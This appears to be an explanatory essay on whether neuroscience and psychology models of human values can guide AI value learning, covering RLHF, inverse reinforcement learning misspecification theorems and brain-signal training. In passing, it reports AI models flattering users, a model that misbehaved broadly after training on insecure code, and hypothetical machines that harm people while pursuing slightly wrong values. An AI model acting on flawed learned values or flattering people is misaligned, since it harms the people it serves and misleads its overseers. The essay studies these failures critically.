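# Can Neuropsychological Models of Human Values Be Validated Well Enough to Guide Machine Value Learning?

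## Value learning and the part a model of human values could play

Value learning is an area of artificial intelligence research in which a machine infers what people value from evidence about them. Its supporters think human values are too intricate, and conflict too often, for programmers to specify correctly as goals, and that a capable machine with slightly wrong goals could do serious harm. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, give the example of a domestic robot that cooks dinner. The robot correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious, but its goals leave out the family's attachment to the animal.

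Some researchers think a machine that learns human values should start from what neuroscience and psychology have found about how people represent value. Whether those findings are reliable enough for this purpose depends partly on how the machine would use them, so this section begins with how value learning works.

Researchers have no settled definition of value alignment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 172 papers, found that definitions vary widely, are often shallow and are sometimes missing. Much technical work avoids this problem by using a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action to represent what an agent is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine finds behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning,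 the machine observes behaviour and infers the reward function behind it.

That inference needs an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do. A diner who orders salad may like salad, or may have misread the menu. The assumed rule by which a person's reward function produces their choices, mistakes included, is the behavioural model. The most common one treats people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. For two options A and B:

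P(A) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

Here R is the reward function and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose tea is worth 2 to someone, coffee is worth 1, and β is 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so the person picks tea about 73% of the time. The probability of picking tea rises to about 95% if β is 3 and falls to 50% if β is 0.

A value learner uses the formula in reverse, to infer values from choices. If a person chooses tea over coffee 73 times in 100 and the learner assumes that β is 1, it infers that tea is worth about one unit more than coffee. If it assumes that β is 3, it infers a gap of only a third of a unit from the same choices. An error in the behavioural model, called misspecification, therefore causes an error in the inferred values, and theorists have studied how large that error can get.

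Companies use the same idea when they train language models on human preference ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, scores each answer. Training adjusts these scores so that the formula above, applied to answers instead of drinks, predicts the raters' picks as well as possible. Companies then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In the standard version, β is the same for everyone, so a careful rater's picks get the same weight as a bored rater's.

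### The candidate models

Several quite different things could count as a neuropsychological model of human values.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow and oxygen in the brain while a person lies still in a scanner. These changes are an indirect sign of which regions are active. fMRI locates activity well but is poor at showing when it occurs. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) reviews fMRI studies that link activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region at the front of the brain, to how much a person values the goods in front of them, whatever their category. Researchers call this activity a value signal. Because it appears across categories, it suggests that the brain compares unlike things in a common currency. The ventral striatum, a deeper structure, shows related activity when people expect a reward.

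A second candidate comes from recordings of dopamine-releasing cells. Their firing seems to track a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, call the link between this signal and reinforcement learning one of the most celebrated successes of computational neuroscience. In the usual notation, the error is r + γV(next) − V(now), where r is the reward just received, V is the reward expected from a situation onward, and γ discounts future reward. The cells fire more after an unexpected drop of juice and less when an expected drop fails to arrive.

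The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven described innate drives by sorting mammalian emotion into seven systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief and play. They placed the circuits for these systems mostly below the cortex, in parts of the brain that humans share with other mammals.

Psychology offers models that need no brain data. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and give small probabilities too much weight. In values questionnaires, such as those of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, people report how important things like security, tradition or achievement are as guiding principles in their lives. Their answers give a profile of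 a person or, when averaged, of a country.

These candidates may not measure the same thing. A prediction error is a learning signal, a vmPFC response accompanies a judgement about a particular option, and a questionnaire records what people say about themselves.

### The proposal of Sarma, Hay and Safron

Sarma and Hay start from the premise that a machine doing inverse reinforcement learning needs some rough initial assumptions about the values it is trying to learn. Better assumptions would let it learn from fewer examples, so it would make fewer mistakes that harm people if it is acting in the world while it learns.

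Sarma and Hay suggest taking the assumptions for value learning from affective neuroscience, the study of the brain systems behind emotion. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. Panksepp and Biven's seven systems represent the mammalian part, and each is associated with certain behaviour and anatomy. CARE, for instance, covers tenderness toward offspring and loved ones, and is associated with the ventromedial hypothalamus and the oxytocin system. Much of what people ordinarily call values would then be a product of intelligent mammals living together for a long time. Sarma and Hay imagine a machine with a mammalian core that analyses all digitised literature, cinema and online news, gradually adding the detail of human society to its picture of human values.

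Sarma and Hay also hope that the core of human values is simpler than everyday disagreement suggests. Two friends who argue over Indian and Italian food may really want spice and noodles, in which case a Thai restaurant suits both. The underlying wants in conflicts between cultures might sometimes be compatible too, but Sarma and Hay offer this only as a possibility and give no evidence that it is true of large conflicts.

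The proposal does not contain a reward function. Its list of seven drives has no numbers, so it can't be used to work out how much fear a parent will tolerate for the sake of a child. The division of human values into parts has also changed. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) offers an alternative in which the second part is human elaborations of mammalian reward systems, such as group affiliation, storytelling and gift giving, and the third is what people arrive at by deliberating about their values. There is no single finished model to test, but researchers can test the underlying findings.

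In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) called for an organised effort to identify and replicate the work on which a neuropsychology of values would rest. Large projects had by then failed to replicate many published results in several sciences. The effort would start with "linchpin" results, whose confirmation would raise confidence in a whole body of research. Researchers would nominate studies on a wiki and then debate them, perhaps under the Delphi protocol, which polls experts in repeated rounds. Sarma and colleagues accepted that replication would not settle every dispute, such as whether emotions are evolved programs or mostly products of social inference. For these disputes they suggested workshops and special issues of journals.

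The paper's stated aim was research "sufficiently validated to play a role in the design of AI systems". It sets no threshold for "sufficiently", such as a required replication rate or a tolerable margin of error, and it does not distinguish uses for which a weak model would be enough from those that need a stronger one. This seems merely to reflect how early the proposal was (by its own description, it is deliberately brief and open-ended), but it leaves the central question unanswered.

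The 2018 paper announced a project on the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers share plans and data, to collect suggestions for studies to replicate. It is unclear whether this led to any replications, but none seem to have been published under the project's name. When Mineault and colleagues summarised the proposal in 2024, they took up the three-part split but left out the replication plan.

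### Three jobs for a model

A neuropsychological model could enter a value-learning machine in three places, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

A model of human values could serve as a prior, a starting guess about what people value. This is the use Sarma and Hay have in mind. In the tea drinker example, suppose the machine considers only two hypotheses: tea is worth one unit more than coffee, or coffee is worth one unit more than tea. With β at 1, each choice of tea multiplies the odds on the tea hypothesis by about 2.7. From even odds, the machine needs to see three more choices of tea than of coffee to pass 95% confidence. If a good model of people sets the starting odds at nine to one for tea, one choice of tea is enough. If a bad model sets them at nine to one for coffee, the machine needs to see six more choices of tea than of coffee. A bad prior therefore slows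 learning, but more observations can correct it, provided that it gives the true hypothesis some probability and nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

A model of human values could serve as the behavioural model, the rule a machine uses to interpret people's choices. Prospect theory is the natural candidate because it describes how people choose based on possible outcomes. If the model includes how strongly people avoid losses, the machine can allow for this when it interprets a refused bet. An error in the behavioural model is harder to correct than a bad prior, because the machine uses the same faulty rule to interpret every new choice.

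A model of human values could also supply the rewards a machine is trained on. A designer might use a measured brain signal as the reward, or write a reward function modelled on human drives. Evidence can correct a prior, and a behavioural model is only used to interpret evidence, but a model that supplies the reward becomes the machine's goal, and the machine will pursue whatever raises that reward. The standard of proof should therefore depend on how the model is used, and be highest for this use.

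### Reading reward functions out of the brain

In their roadmap for neuroscientists and funders of AI safety, Mineault and colleagues argue that the brain may contain mechanisms worth copying, because humans are the only known agents with general intelligence and also explore fairly safely, cope with unfamiliar situations and cooperate. They acknowledge that people also wage war and show systematic biases, so they recommend copying only selected properties. For values, they hope researchers could identify human reward functions, install the useful ones in AI systems, and discard those behind aggression or power-seeking. One feature they find attractive is satiety. Water is worth a lot to a thirsty person and almost nothing after a few glasses. A machine with rewards of that kind would gain less and less from each additional paperclip, and so have less reason to turn the world into paperclips.

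They describe three ways to get at the brain's reward function:

- Trace the wiring. In flies and mice, researchers can map which circuits feed the dopamine cells and work out what those circuits respond to.
- Work back from prediction errors. If dopamine cells report r + γV(next) − V(now), then someone who has the error and the two expectations can solve for r.
- Combine inverse reinforcement learning with brain recordings, so that the recordings narrow down what behaviour alone leaves open.

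Mineault and colleagues' best example of a learned, abstract reward comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises. Its dopamine cells fire in bursts when its singing comes out better than expected, and dip when it comes out worse, so its brain is evidently scoring the song against a memory. Mineault and colleagues suggest that human rewards such as money or aesthetic taste may work similarly. That is a guess by analogy, and birdsong is very different from a value such as fairness.

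They acknowledged that human rewards are internal, have many components, and change with bodily state and over a lifetime. Laboratory studies of reward in people mostly use tasks that isolate one mechanism, such as choosing between two slot machines, and these tasks are poorly suited to revealing what people care about. Inverse reinforcement learning works only on small problems, under assumptions about rationality that probably do not hold. They also considered trying to infer the brain's objective indirectly, by finding the artificial network that best matches brain recordings. For vision, where this work is most advanced, the match scores had hardly changed in six years.

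Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has taken the innate-drives idea further than Sarma and Hay did. As Mineault and colleagues summarise it, his model divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up about 96% of the brain by Byrnes's rough estimate, learns from scratch within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes largely from the genes and supplies the rewards that drive the learning. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) makes the related argument that a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system.

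If that picture is right, the part worth reverse-engineering is small. It is still difficult to reverse-engineer, because genes cannot specify in advance which pattern of activity in a particular person's cortex will come to mean "someone is insulting me", yet that pattern has to trigger the right innate reaction (Byrnes, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, 2026). Byrnes has sketched a circuit that might link the two.

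Byrnes's current plan, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), concerns a hypothetical future AI that learns the way the cortex does and has a slot in its code for a reward function. He considers filling the slot with something like two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward does the same for a friend's feelings about oneself, and Byrnes thinks that pride, honesty and respect for norms grow out of it. He does not want to copy human instincts exactly. For instance, he would leave out the reversed versions of these drives that people feel toward enemies, though he worries that removing spite might interfere with the way one mind briefly simulates another's feelings. He also worries that a powerful machine with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone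 to tables on heroin drips.

Byrnes's discussion of honesty shows how much this plan depends on getting the psychology right. One account holds that people are honest mainly because they can imagine getting caught. Another holds that they take pride in being honest, even when nobody could find out. Both accounts fit much of ordinary human conduct, but under the first, a machine so capable that nobody could ever catch it would have no reason to be honest. Byrnes argues the point with himself in a long dialogue and leans toward the second account. He describes the plan as far short of where it needs to be, and next intends to check his ideas about drives against research on human personality.

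### Training on brain data

Several groups have already fed brain recordings into machine learning systems on a small scale. Most have used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG can detect an error-related potential, a brief response that occurs when a person perceives a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that this response is appealing because it is involuntary, so a person can give feedback just by watching.

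In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a decoder used EEG to estimate how likely an observer was to see a simulated robot's latest action as an error, and the researchers added that estimate to the robot's reward. The mean success rate was 0.22 without the brain signal, 0.37 when the signal had a weight of 0.3, and 0.14 at a weight of 0.5. The results vary by 0.3 to 0.45 either side of these means, so the best weight is unclear, but they don't support the idea that giving the brain signal more weight is always better.

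In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood oxygen near the surface of the brain with light. They built on *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), which mapped such signals to how well an agent was performing. Their data came from 21 people who watched or steered a simulated robot as it picked up a cube. The robot learned faster when the decoded signal adjusted its running estimates of how good each action was, but using the signal in the reward instead made little or no difference. Scrambling the decoder's output shrank the gains, which is decent evidence that the brain signal was responsible for them.

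The decoder learned to predict from the signal whether the robot's action was close to that of a near-optimal controller. Santaniello and colleagues assumed that the participants judged the actions the same way, and they list this assumption among their limitations. A decoder trained in this way tracks how well a task is going, which is not enough to show what the person watching values.

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring preference. Ten people rated computer-generated images as satisfactory or not, and the best classifier identified the rating from their EEG about 81% of the time. When the system detected dissatisfaction, it rewrote the prompt and made a new image, without changing the underlying model. The researchers dropped every trial in which a person rated the same image differently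 the second time, so the 81% applies only to images that people rated the same way both times. The system is meant for people who cannot speak or move easily, for whom it could be valuable, but pressing a button would be more accurate for anyone else.

Researchers can also train large models on fMRI recordings. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) describes speech models fine-tuned to predict listeners' brain responses. The fine-tuning reduced the data the models needed from each new listener by a factor of five. This work concerns language and does not address values.

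Donoso proposes adding a term to the RLHF objective. The language model would train to maximise the reward model's score plus a weighted signal from valuation regions such as the vmPFC, minus the usual penalty for drift. Since nobody can scan a person for every answer, a second model would predict the signal for answers that no human has seen. The proposal is theoretical, and Donoso notes that little research has been done on guiding machines with the brain's higher-level valuation signals. The robot and image experiments do not fill this gap, because EEG and fNIRS mainly pick up the cortex, and fNIRS only its surface, so neither measures the ventral striatum well. The value signal most studied with fMRI has so far played almost no part in training an AI.

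### Whether a model is needed at all

There is a good case that value learning does not need a neuropsychological model of human values. Language models have learned a great deal about human values from text, and companies then adjust them with ratings, without using such a model. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, want cognitive scientists to play a larger part, but they concede that the field has so far had a limited role in how companies build the most advanced systems. Text also has advantages over brain data. People use it to say what they value, give reasons, argue and express regret, and researchers can see little of that in a single choice or in the oxygen level of a patch of cortex.

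This objection is strongest against using the model as a prior. Sarma and Hay imagined in 2016 a machine that would start from a mammalian core and read the whole digitised record of human culture. Language models have since been trained on much of that record without such a core. They already have a detailed starting guess about human values, and seven drives would probably add little to it. Cost also weakens the case for brain data. Donoso cites a useful test, under which brain data are worth having when they are cheaper than behavioural data or when people's behaviour cannot reveal the information. The first condition rarely holds today, so supporters of brain data need to show that the second one does.

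The objection is weaker against the behavioural model, because RLHF already contains one in the Boltzmann formula, which is a crude psychological claim about raters. Voudouris and colleagues point to decades of research showing that irrelevant alternatives and arbitrary starting numbers shift people's judgements, and that people tend to settle for the first acceptable option. They argue that the same distortions get into the feedback that trains AI systems, and they describe the resulting alignment as fragile. For example, models flatter their users, and a better account of why raters reward flattery might help to correct this. They also cite a model that began to misbehave broadly after training on examples of insecure computer code. A better model of raters probably would not have prevented that, since the problem did not come from anyone's ratings.

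For rewards, much depends on what kind of machine people build. Byrnes is writing about brain-like AI, not language models, and he says he does not know how to take a complicated aim described in words and install it as such an AI's motivation. If he is right, a brain-like AI could read everything ever written about human values and still not be motivated by them, and somebody would have to write its reward function by some other means.

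## How errors in the model of people become errors in the learned values

A behavioural model can be useful without being perfect. How accurate it needs to be depends on whether small errors in it cause similarly small errors in the inferred reward function or much larger ones.

Suppose a woman discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per period, so a reward one period away is worth 90% of the same reward now. She can have 10 now or a concert ticket in five periods. The ticket would be worth 16 to her on the day, but five periods ahead it is worth 16 × 0.9⁵, or about 9.4, so she takes the 10. A machine that observes this choice has the correct value for the 10 but must infer the ticket's value, and it assumes her discount factor is 0.95. It infers that the ticket's value times 0.95⁵ (about 0.774) must be less than 10, so the ticket must be worth less than about 12.9. When the machine later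 chooses for her between 14 now and the same ticket now, it takes the 14, which leaves her worse off by 2.

More data of the same kind would not help. If the machine offered her many different sums, it would find that she switches at about 9.4 and infer that the ticket is worth 12.2 to her, wrongly counting her impatience as a lack of interest in the concert. The error also grows with the delay. With the same wrong discount rate, the machine would undervalue the ticket by 24% at a delay of five periods and by 66% at twenty.

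Nothing warns the machine when its model of human behaviour is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this kind of error behavioural misspecification, and notes that the algorithm still produces a well-defined reward function, which need not be the person's own. The paper distinguishes it from statistical misspecification, where the functions the learner can fit are not flexible enough to represent the behaviour. A larger neural network might fix a statistical error, but if the behavioural model is wrong, the larger network would only fit that model more exactly.

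### Errors about what people saw and could do

A behavioural model also contains assumptions about people's circumstances. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies wrong assumptions about the choice set, the options a person was choosing between. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she never noticed a cheaper, fuller one. A robot that assumes she considered both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

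Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. They measured regret, the value the robot lost by being wrong about which routes the person had chosen from. Median regret was zero in all five kinds of mismatch they tested, so the error usually made no difference to what the robot did. It did more harm in one kind of mismatch, where only the robot had considered the best route and the person had options the robot did not know about. Mean regret there was 2.06 and the maximum was 24.7, compared with means of about 0 and 0.23 for the two most similar kinds of mismatch.

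The high regret came from cases where the robot learned the opposite of the truth. For example, a person who has only bad routes to choose from picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly assumes that all the alternatives were shorter and safer, so it infers that the person prefers lava and longer routes. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, because this makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. That seems sensible on average, although the peanut robot went wrong by assuming too large a choice set.

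Missing data can also lead a learner to infer misleading rewards. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) points out that a doctor may act on something nobody entered in the patient's record, so that a good decision looks like a poor one. The paper's method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions look optimal. People also change as they gain experience, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human errors assumed that the way a person acts stays fixed.

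A model of human motives would not prevent most of these errors. Even with a perfect model of what shoppers want, the peanut robot could still have gone wrong because it had no model of what they notice.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether the error in the behavioural model limits the error in the inferred reward. They represented the reward function by one or more numerical parameters and measured the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model predicts a person's choice probabilities exactly and rises as the predictions get worse. If someone picks tea 73% of the time, a model that predicts 70% has a divergence of about 0.002, and a model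 that predicts 50% has a divergence of about 0.11.

The first result, a negative one, applies when actions vary continuously, like the position of a slider. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward parameters the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible value. This happens even though each observed action is the one that person was most likely to take.

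The proof constructs a person with an unusual bias. Suppose this person sets a slider between 0 and 1 and prefers low settings, but has a very strong bias toward a tiny range of settings right next to 1. The range is so narrow that the person rarely chooses a setting in it, so the model's predictions are nearly perfect overall. But if the only action in the data is 1, the learner infers that the person likes high settings. Hong and colleagues call such a bias adversarial because it has to fall on exactly the actions that the learner observes. They think it is unlikely in practice, and it is hard to see why a real human bias would line up with a dataset in this way.

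Their second result is positive, and depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Take any action and plot the logarithm of its probability against the reward parameter. The condition requires the curve to bend downward everywhere by at least some fixed amount, c, so it can have at most one peak. In words, if raising the parameter has started to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. If both the real person and the assumed model satisfy the condition, then:

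expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the model from the person's behaviour

The average covers only the situations the person actually gets into, so it doesn't count the model's errors about situations that never arise. The constant c reflects how much behaviour reveals about the reward. If c is large, a small change in what people want clearly changes what they do, and the bound is tight. With c at 1 and a divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.02, or a distance of about 0.14. Halving the distance the bound allows means cutting the divergence to a quarter, because the bound is on the squared distance.

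Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence that particular biases can cause. For a wrong discount rate, the bound is proportional to the gap between the assumed rate and the real one. But with two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and the discount rates from the concert example, the bound is 40, which is so loose that it rules out almost nothing. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that improving the model is worthwhile than as a way to certify a particular model. Even that evidence is limited, because a better model is only sure to lower the bound, and the error itself could in principle increase.

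The experiments were encouraging. In grid worlds, the learner assumed that simulated people were noisily rational, but they actually either underestimated their chance of slipping or cared too much about the near future. The reward error grew as the learner's model diverged from their behaviour, but small divergences never caused large errors. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, when the simulated players misjudged their thrusters or were still learning the game.

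Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. As they moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the reward error fell steadily. This is evidence that naturally occurring mistakes need not be adversarial. However, the learner had to infer only one number, the horizontal position of the landing pad, and the researchers could check its answer because they had placed the pad themselves. Human values involve many more unknowns, and nobody knows the correct values to check an answer against.

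### When they do not

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They first rejected Hong and colleagues' measure of distance between reward functions. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change the best behavior, but the original and multiplied functions can be very far apart by this measure. A reward function with tiny numbers is also very close to its own negative, even though the best behavior under one is the worst under the other.

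They used a measure called a STARC distance instead, which compares how two reward functions rank policies. A policy is a complete rule for how to act in every situation. The calculation has three steps:

- Remove the differences that cannot affect the ranking. One kind moves reward earlier or later in a way that discounting exactly cancels. Another moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average.
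- Rescale both functions to the same overall size.
- Take the ordinary distance between the results and halve it.

The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It also gives an upper bound on how much value a machine could lose, relative to the range of values available, by following one function when the other is correct. Skalse and Abate considered EPIC, the most widely used alternative, but EPIC counts some differences that the first step removes. The EPIC distance between two reward functions can therefore be almost at its maximum even when they are impossible to distinguish from behaviour.

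They used this distance to work out exactly which errors a learner can tolerate. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality is safe only if the real person acts as a Boltzmann-rational person with slightly different values would. Most of the biases that psychologists study do not obviously meet this condition.

Skalse and Abate next showed that a learner is safe against every small deviation in behaviour only if reward functions that are far apart always produce behaviour that is far apart. Otherwise, a small deviation could make one reward function look like the other. No continuous behavioural model meets this requirement. A model is continuous if small changes in rewards cause only small changes in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann model. With β at 1, someone for whom tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee picks tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75%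 of the time, so a tiny error in the model can reverse the inferred preference.

This seems minor, because someone nearly indifferent loses very little by getting the wrong drink. Skalse and Abate agree that such cases are not very worrying alone, but they show that excluding reward functions with tiny numbers does not solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that almost entirely cancel out, leaving only a weak preference.

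Their results about discounting are more troubling. Suppose that taking the scenic route brings an extra reward of 90 at once and an extra penalty of 100 one period later. To someone who discounts by 0.9, this package is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100, which is zero, so adding it to the reward function would not change the person's behaviour, and a machine could not tell from that behaviour whether it was there. But if the machine discounts by 0.95, it values the package at −5. If the numbers are 9,000 and 10,000 instead, the package is still worth zero to the person but −500 to the machine, which could outweigh everything else in the reward function.

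A machine that observes the same behaviour in two cases must infer the same reward function in both. If the two true reward functions are opposites, at a distance of 1, the inferred one must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. Skalse and Abate proved that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible in any environment where actions make a difference, however close the assumed discount rate is to the real one. If the two rates are closer together, the hidden package only has to be larger to produce the same error.

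As with discounting, any error, however small, in the assumed dynamics (how likely each action is to lead to each outcome) is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose a person correctly believes that a button gives tea or coffee with equal probability. The button is worth 2 to them if tea is worth 4 and coffee nothing, or if coffee is worth 4 and tea nothing. A machine whose model gives tea a 90% chance would value the button at 3.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, and watching the person press it does not reveal which case is true.

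Errors in β, the noise parameter, are harmless by this measure. Skalse and Abate (2023) had already proved this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a framework that classed reward functions only as equivalent or not. With the wrong β, the machine in the tea drinker example misjudges how strongly the person prefers tea, but it still serves tea. That error could matter when a machine weighs one person's preference for tea against another's for coffee. The result also requires β to be the same for all of a person's choices. If people are noisier about some things than others, assuming a single β can distort the ranking of their preferences as well as their strength.

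### Why the two results differ

The positive theorem and the negative ones do not contradict each other. They differ partly in how they measure distance, and Skalse and Abate have the better argument here, because what matters is what a machine would do with the learned reward. The larger difference is in what the theorems assume about the possible reward functions.

Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity, so that only one set of reward parameters fits the data best. This rules out the scenic-route package, which requires many reward functions that fit the data equally well. Skalse and Abate object that real data usually fit many reward functions, and that log-concavity is an opaque condition which the earlier paper left mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues had found that sensible behaviour violates the condition in a simple three-by-three grid, because moving up is the best choice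 when the parameter is low or high, but not in between. They also warned that relying on their bound where the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without the user knowing it.

The negative theorems also have a weakness, because they only address what a learner can guarantee. A single pair of awkward reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the learner does well on nearly all the others. Skalse and Abate say that this is a worst-case analysis. A person whose real values include a reward of 9,000 followed by a penalty of 10,000, balanced to match their own discount rate, would be very unusual. In the concert example, the only unknown was the value of one ticket, and the machine's error was 24%, which is bad but limited.

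*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows how much depends on the assumptions. If the expert's behaviour fits a reward function close to the true one and the paper's assumptions hold, the error in the learned reward stays bounded, and the reward carries over to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour does.

Neuropsychology could help restrict the set of reward functions that the learner considers, which Skalse and Abate note might avoid some of their negative results. If human values were built from a few drives, a learner could ignore reward functions with huge hidden packages and estimate only the weight of each drive, which would bring it closer to the conditions of the positive theorem. But they also note that the restricted set must contain the true reward function. If it doesn't, the restriction becomes another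 error that data cannot correct. A model of drives used in this way would therefore need stronger evidence than one used as a starting guess.

Better psychology can also improve the behavioural model directly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept that behavioural psychology can make such models increasingly accurate, but think that no model will ever be completely free of error. They cite hyperbolic discounting as one place where the standard models fall short, since people discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, while most learning algorithms use one constant rate. Their earlier 2024 paper left open whether a theorem like the one for constant rates applies to hyperbolic discounting.

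### Knowing what kind of mistake people make

The theorems leave typical errors uncertain, so simulations are a useful supplement. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known biases because they could not have run a reliable test on real people. Checking an inferred reward function against a real person's requires knowing the person's true reward function, and any method of finding it relies on assumptions about the person's biases.

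The simulated people departed from perfect rationality in eight ways, including random noise, optimism, an illusion of control, short-sightedness, and a bias modelled on prospect theory. Each person acted in small random environments, and the learner had to work out which of 64 possible reward functions the person had.

When the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, its inferences were very poor, and it could do worse than if it had ignored the evidence. In one grid, a short-sighted person chose a small nearby reward because a larger one was too far away to enter their planning. A learner that assumed the person had considered both rewards concluded that the small one must be nearly as good as the large one.

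The learner often did much better when it was given the right type of bias, even if the strength was wrong. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness also did less harm than assuming random noise. This helps anyone validating a psychological model, because establishing that people are short-sighted is easier than measuring by how much. These results are compatible with the theorem that any error in the discount rate breaks the guarantee, because the simulated learner chose among only 64 simple reward functions, which could include few of the pathological ones.

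Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour, provided that the learner has the right model of the bias. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged into traffic in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, but short-sighted drivers who badly wanted to go fast would leave the road to overtake. The learner started with a 25% probability on the true reward function, out of four candidates. It could barely improve on this when drivers had the longest planning horizon, but typically reached about 50% when they had the shortest. Every type of bias was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength, except the one modelled on prospect theory, which is the natural candidate for a behavioural model.

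These results came from simulations in which each person had one bias and the researchers knew its mathematical form. Real people have a mixture of biases, some of which psychologists may not have discovered, and a machine cannot work out from choices alone which ones a person has.

Language model training has the same problem, because raters have biases too. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lets the rationality parameter β vary from one comparison to the next. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability that a rater's pick reflects a cognitive bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy. If that probability is high, the comparison gets a low β and has little influence on the reward model. The judge considers the answer the rater picked as well as the question, so a rater who avoids a well-known bias still gets full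 weight.

Horter and colleagues tested this on a set of questions designed to trigger biases, with training data in which the biased answer won three times out of four. Before training, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. That share rose to 67.6% after training with varying β and fell to about 1.8% after training with a fixed β. Changing the fixed value made almost no difference. This fits the theory, because a wrong but constant β only rescales the rewards and cannot correct a bias that pushes most of the ratings the same way.

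The method depends on how well the judge identifies biases. When the judge identified a bias correctly more than 85% of the time, the model trained with varying β gave the unbiased answer over 80 percentage points more often than the one trained with a fixed β, but the gain was at most one percentage point when the judge was close to guessing. The researchers also created the biased ratings artificially, for questions where they had an unbiased answer for comparison. Many disagreements about values have no such answer, and a judge might then discount sincere preferences as mistakes. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism but argue that they reinterpret people's answers only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. The method therefore relies on the psychology behind its list of biases being sound.

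### Acting on slightly wrong values

A small error in the learned reward function can do great harm if a powerful machine optimises that function. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models a machine whose values pass a test of closeness to human values and that then pushes the world towards whatever it values most.

In one of their examples, a machine controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last setting makes two trains crash. The machine assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the crash at 1, so it will crash the trains even though it is right about three of the four settings.

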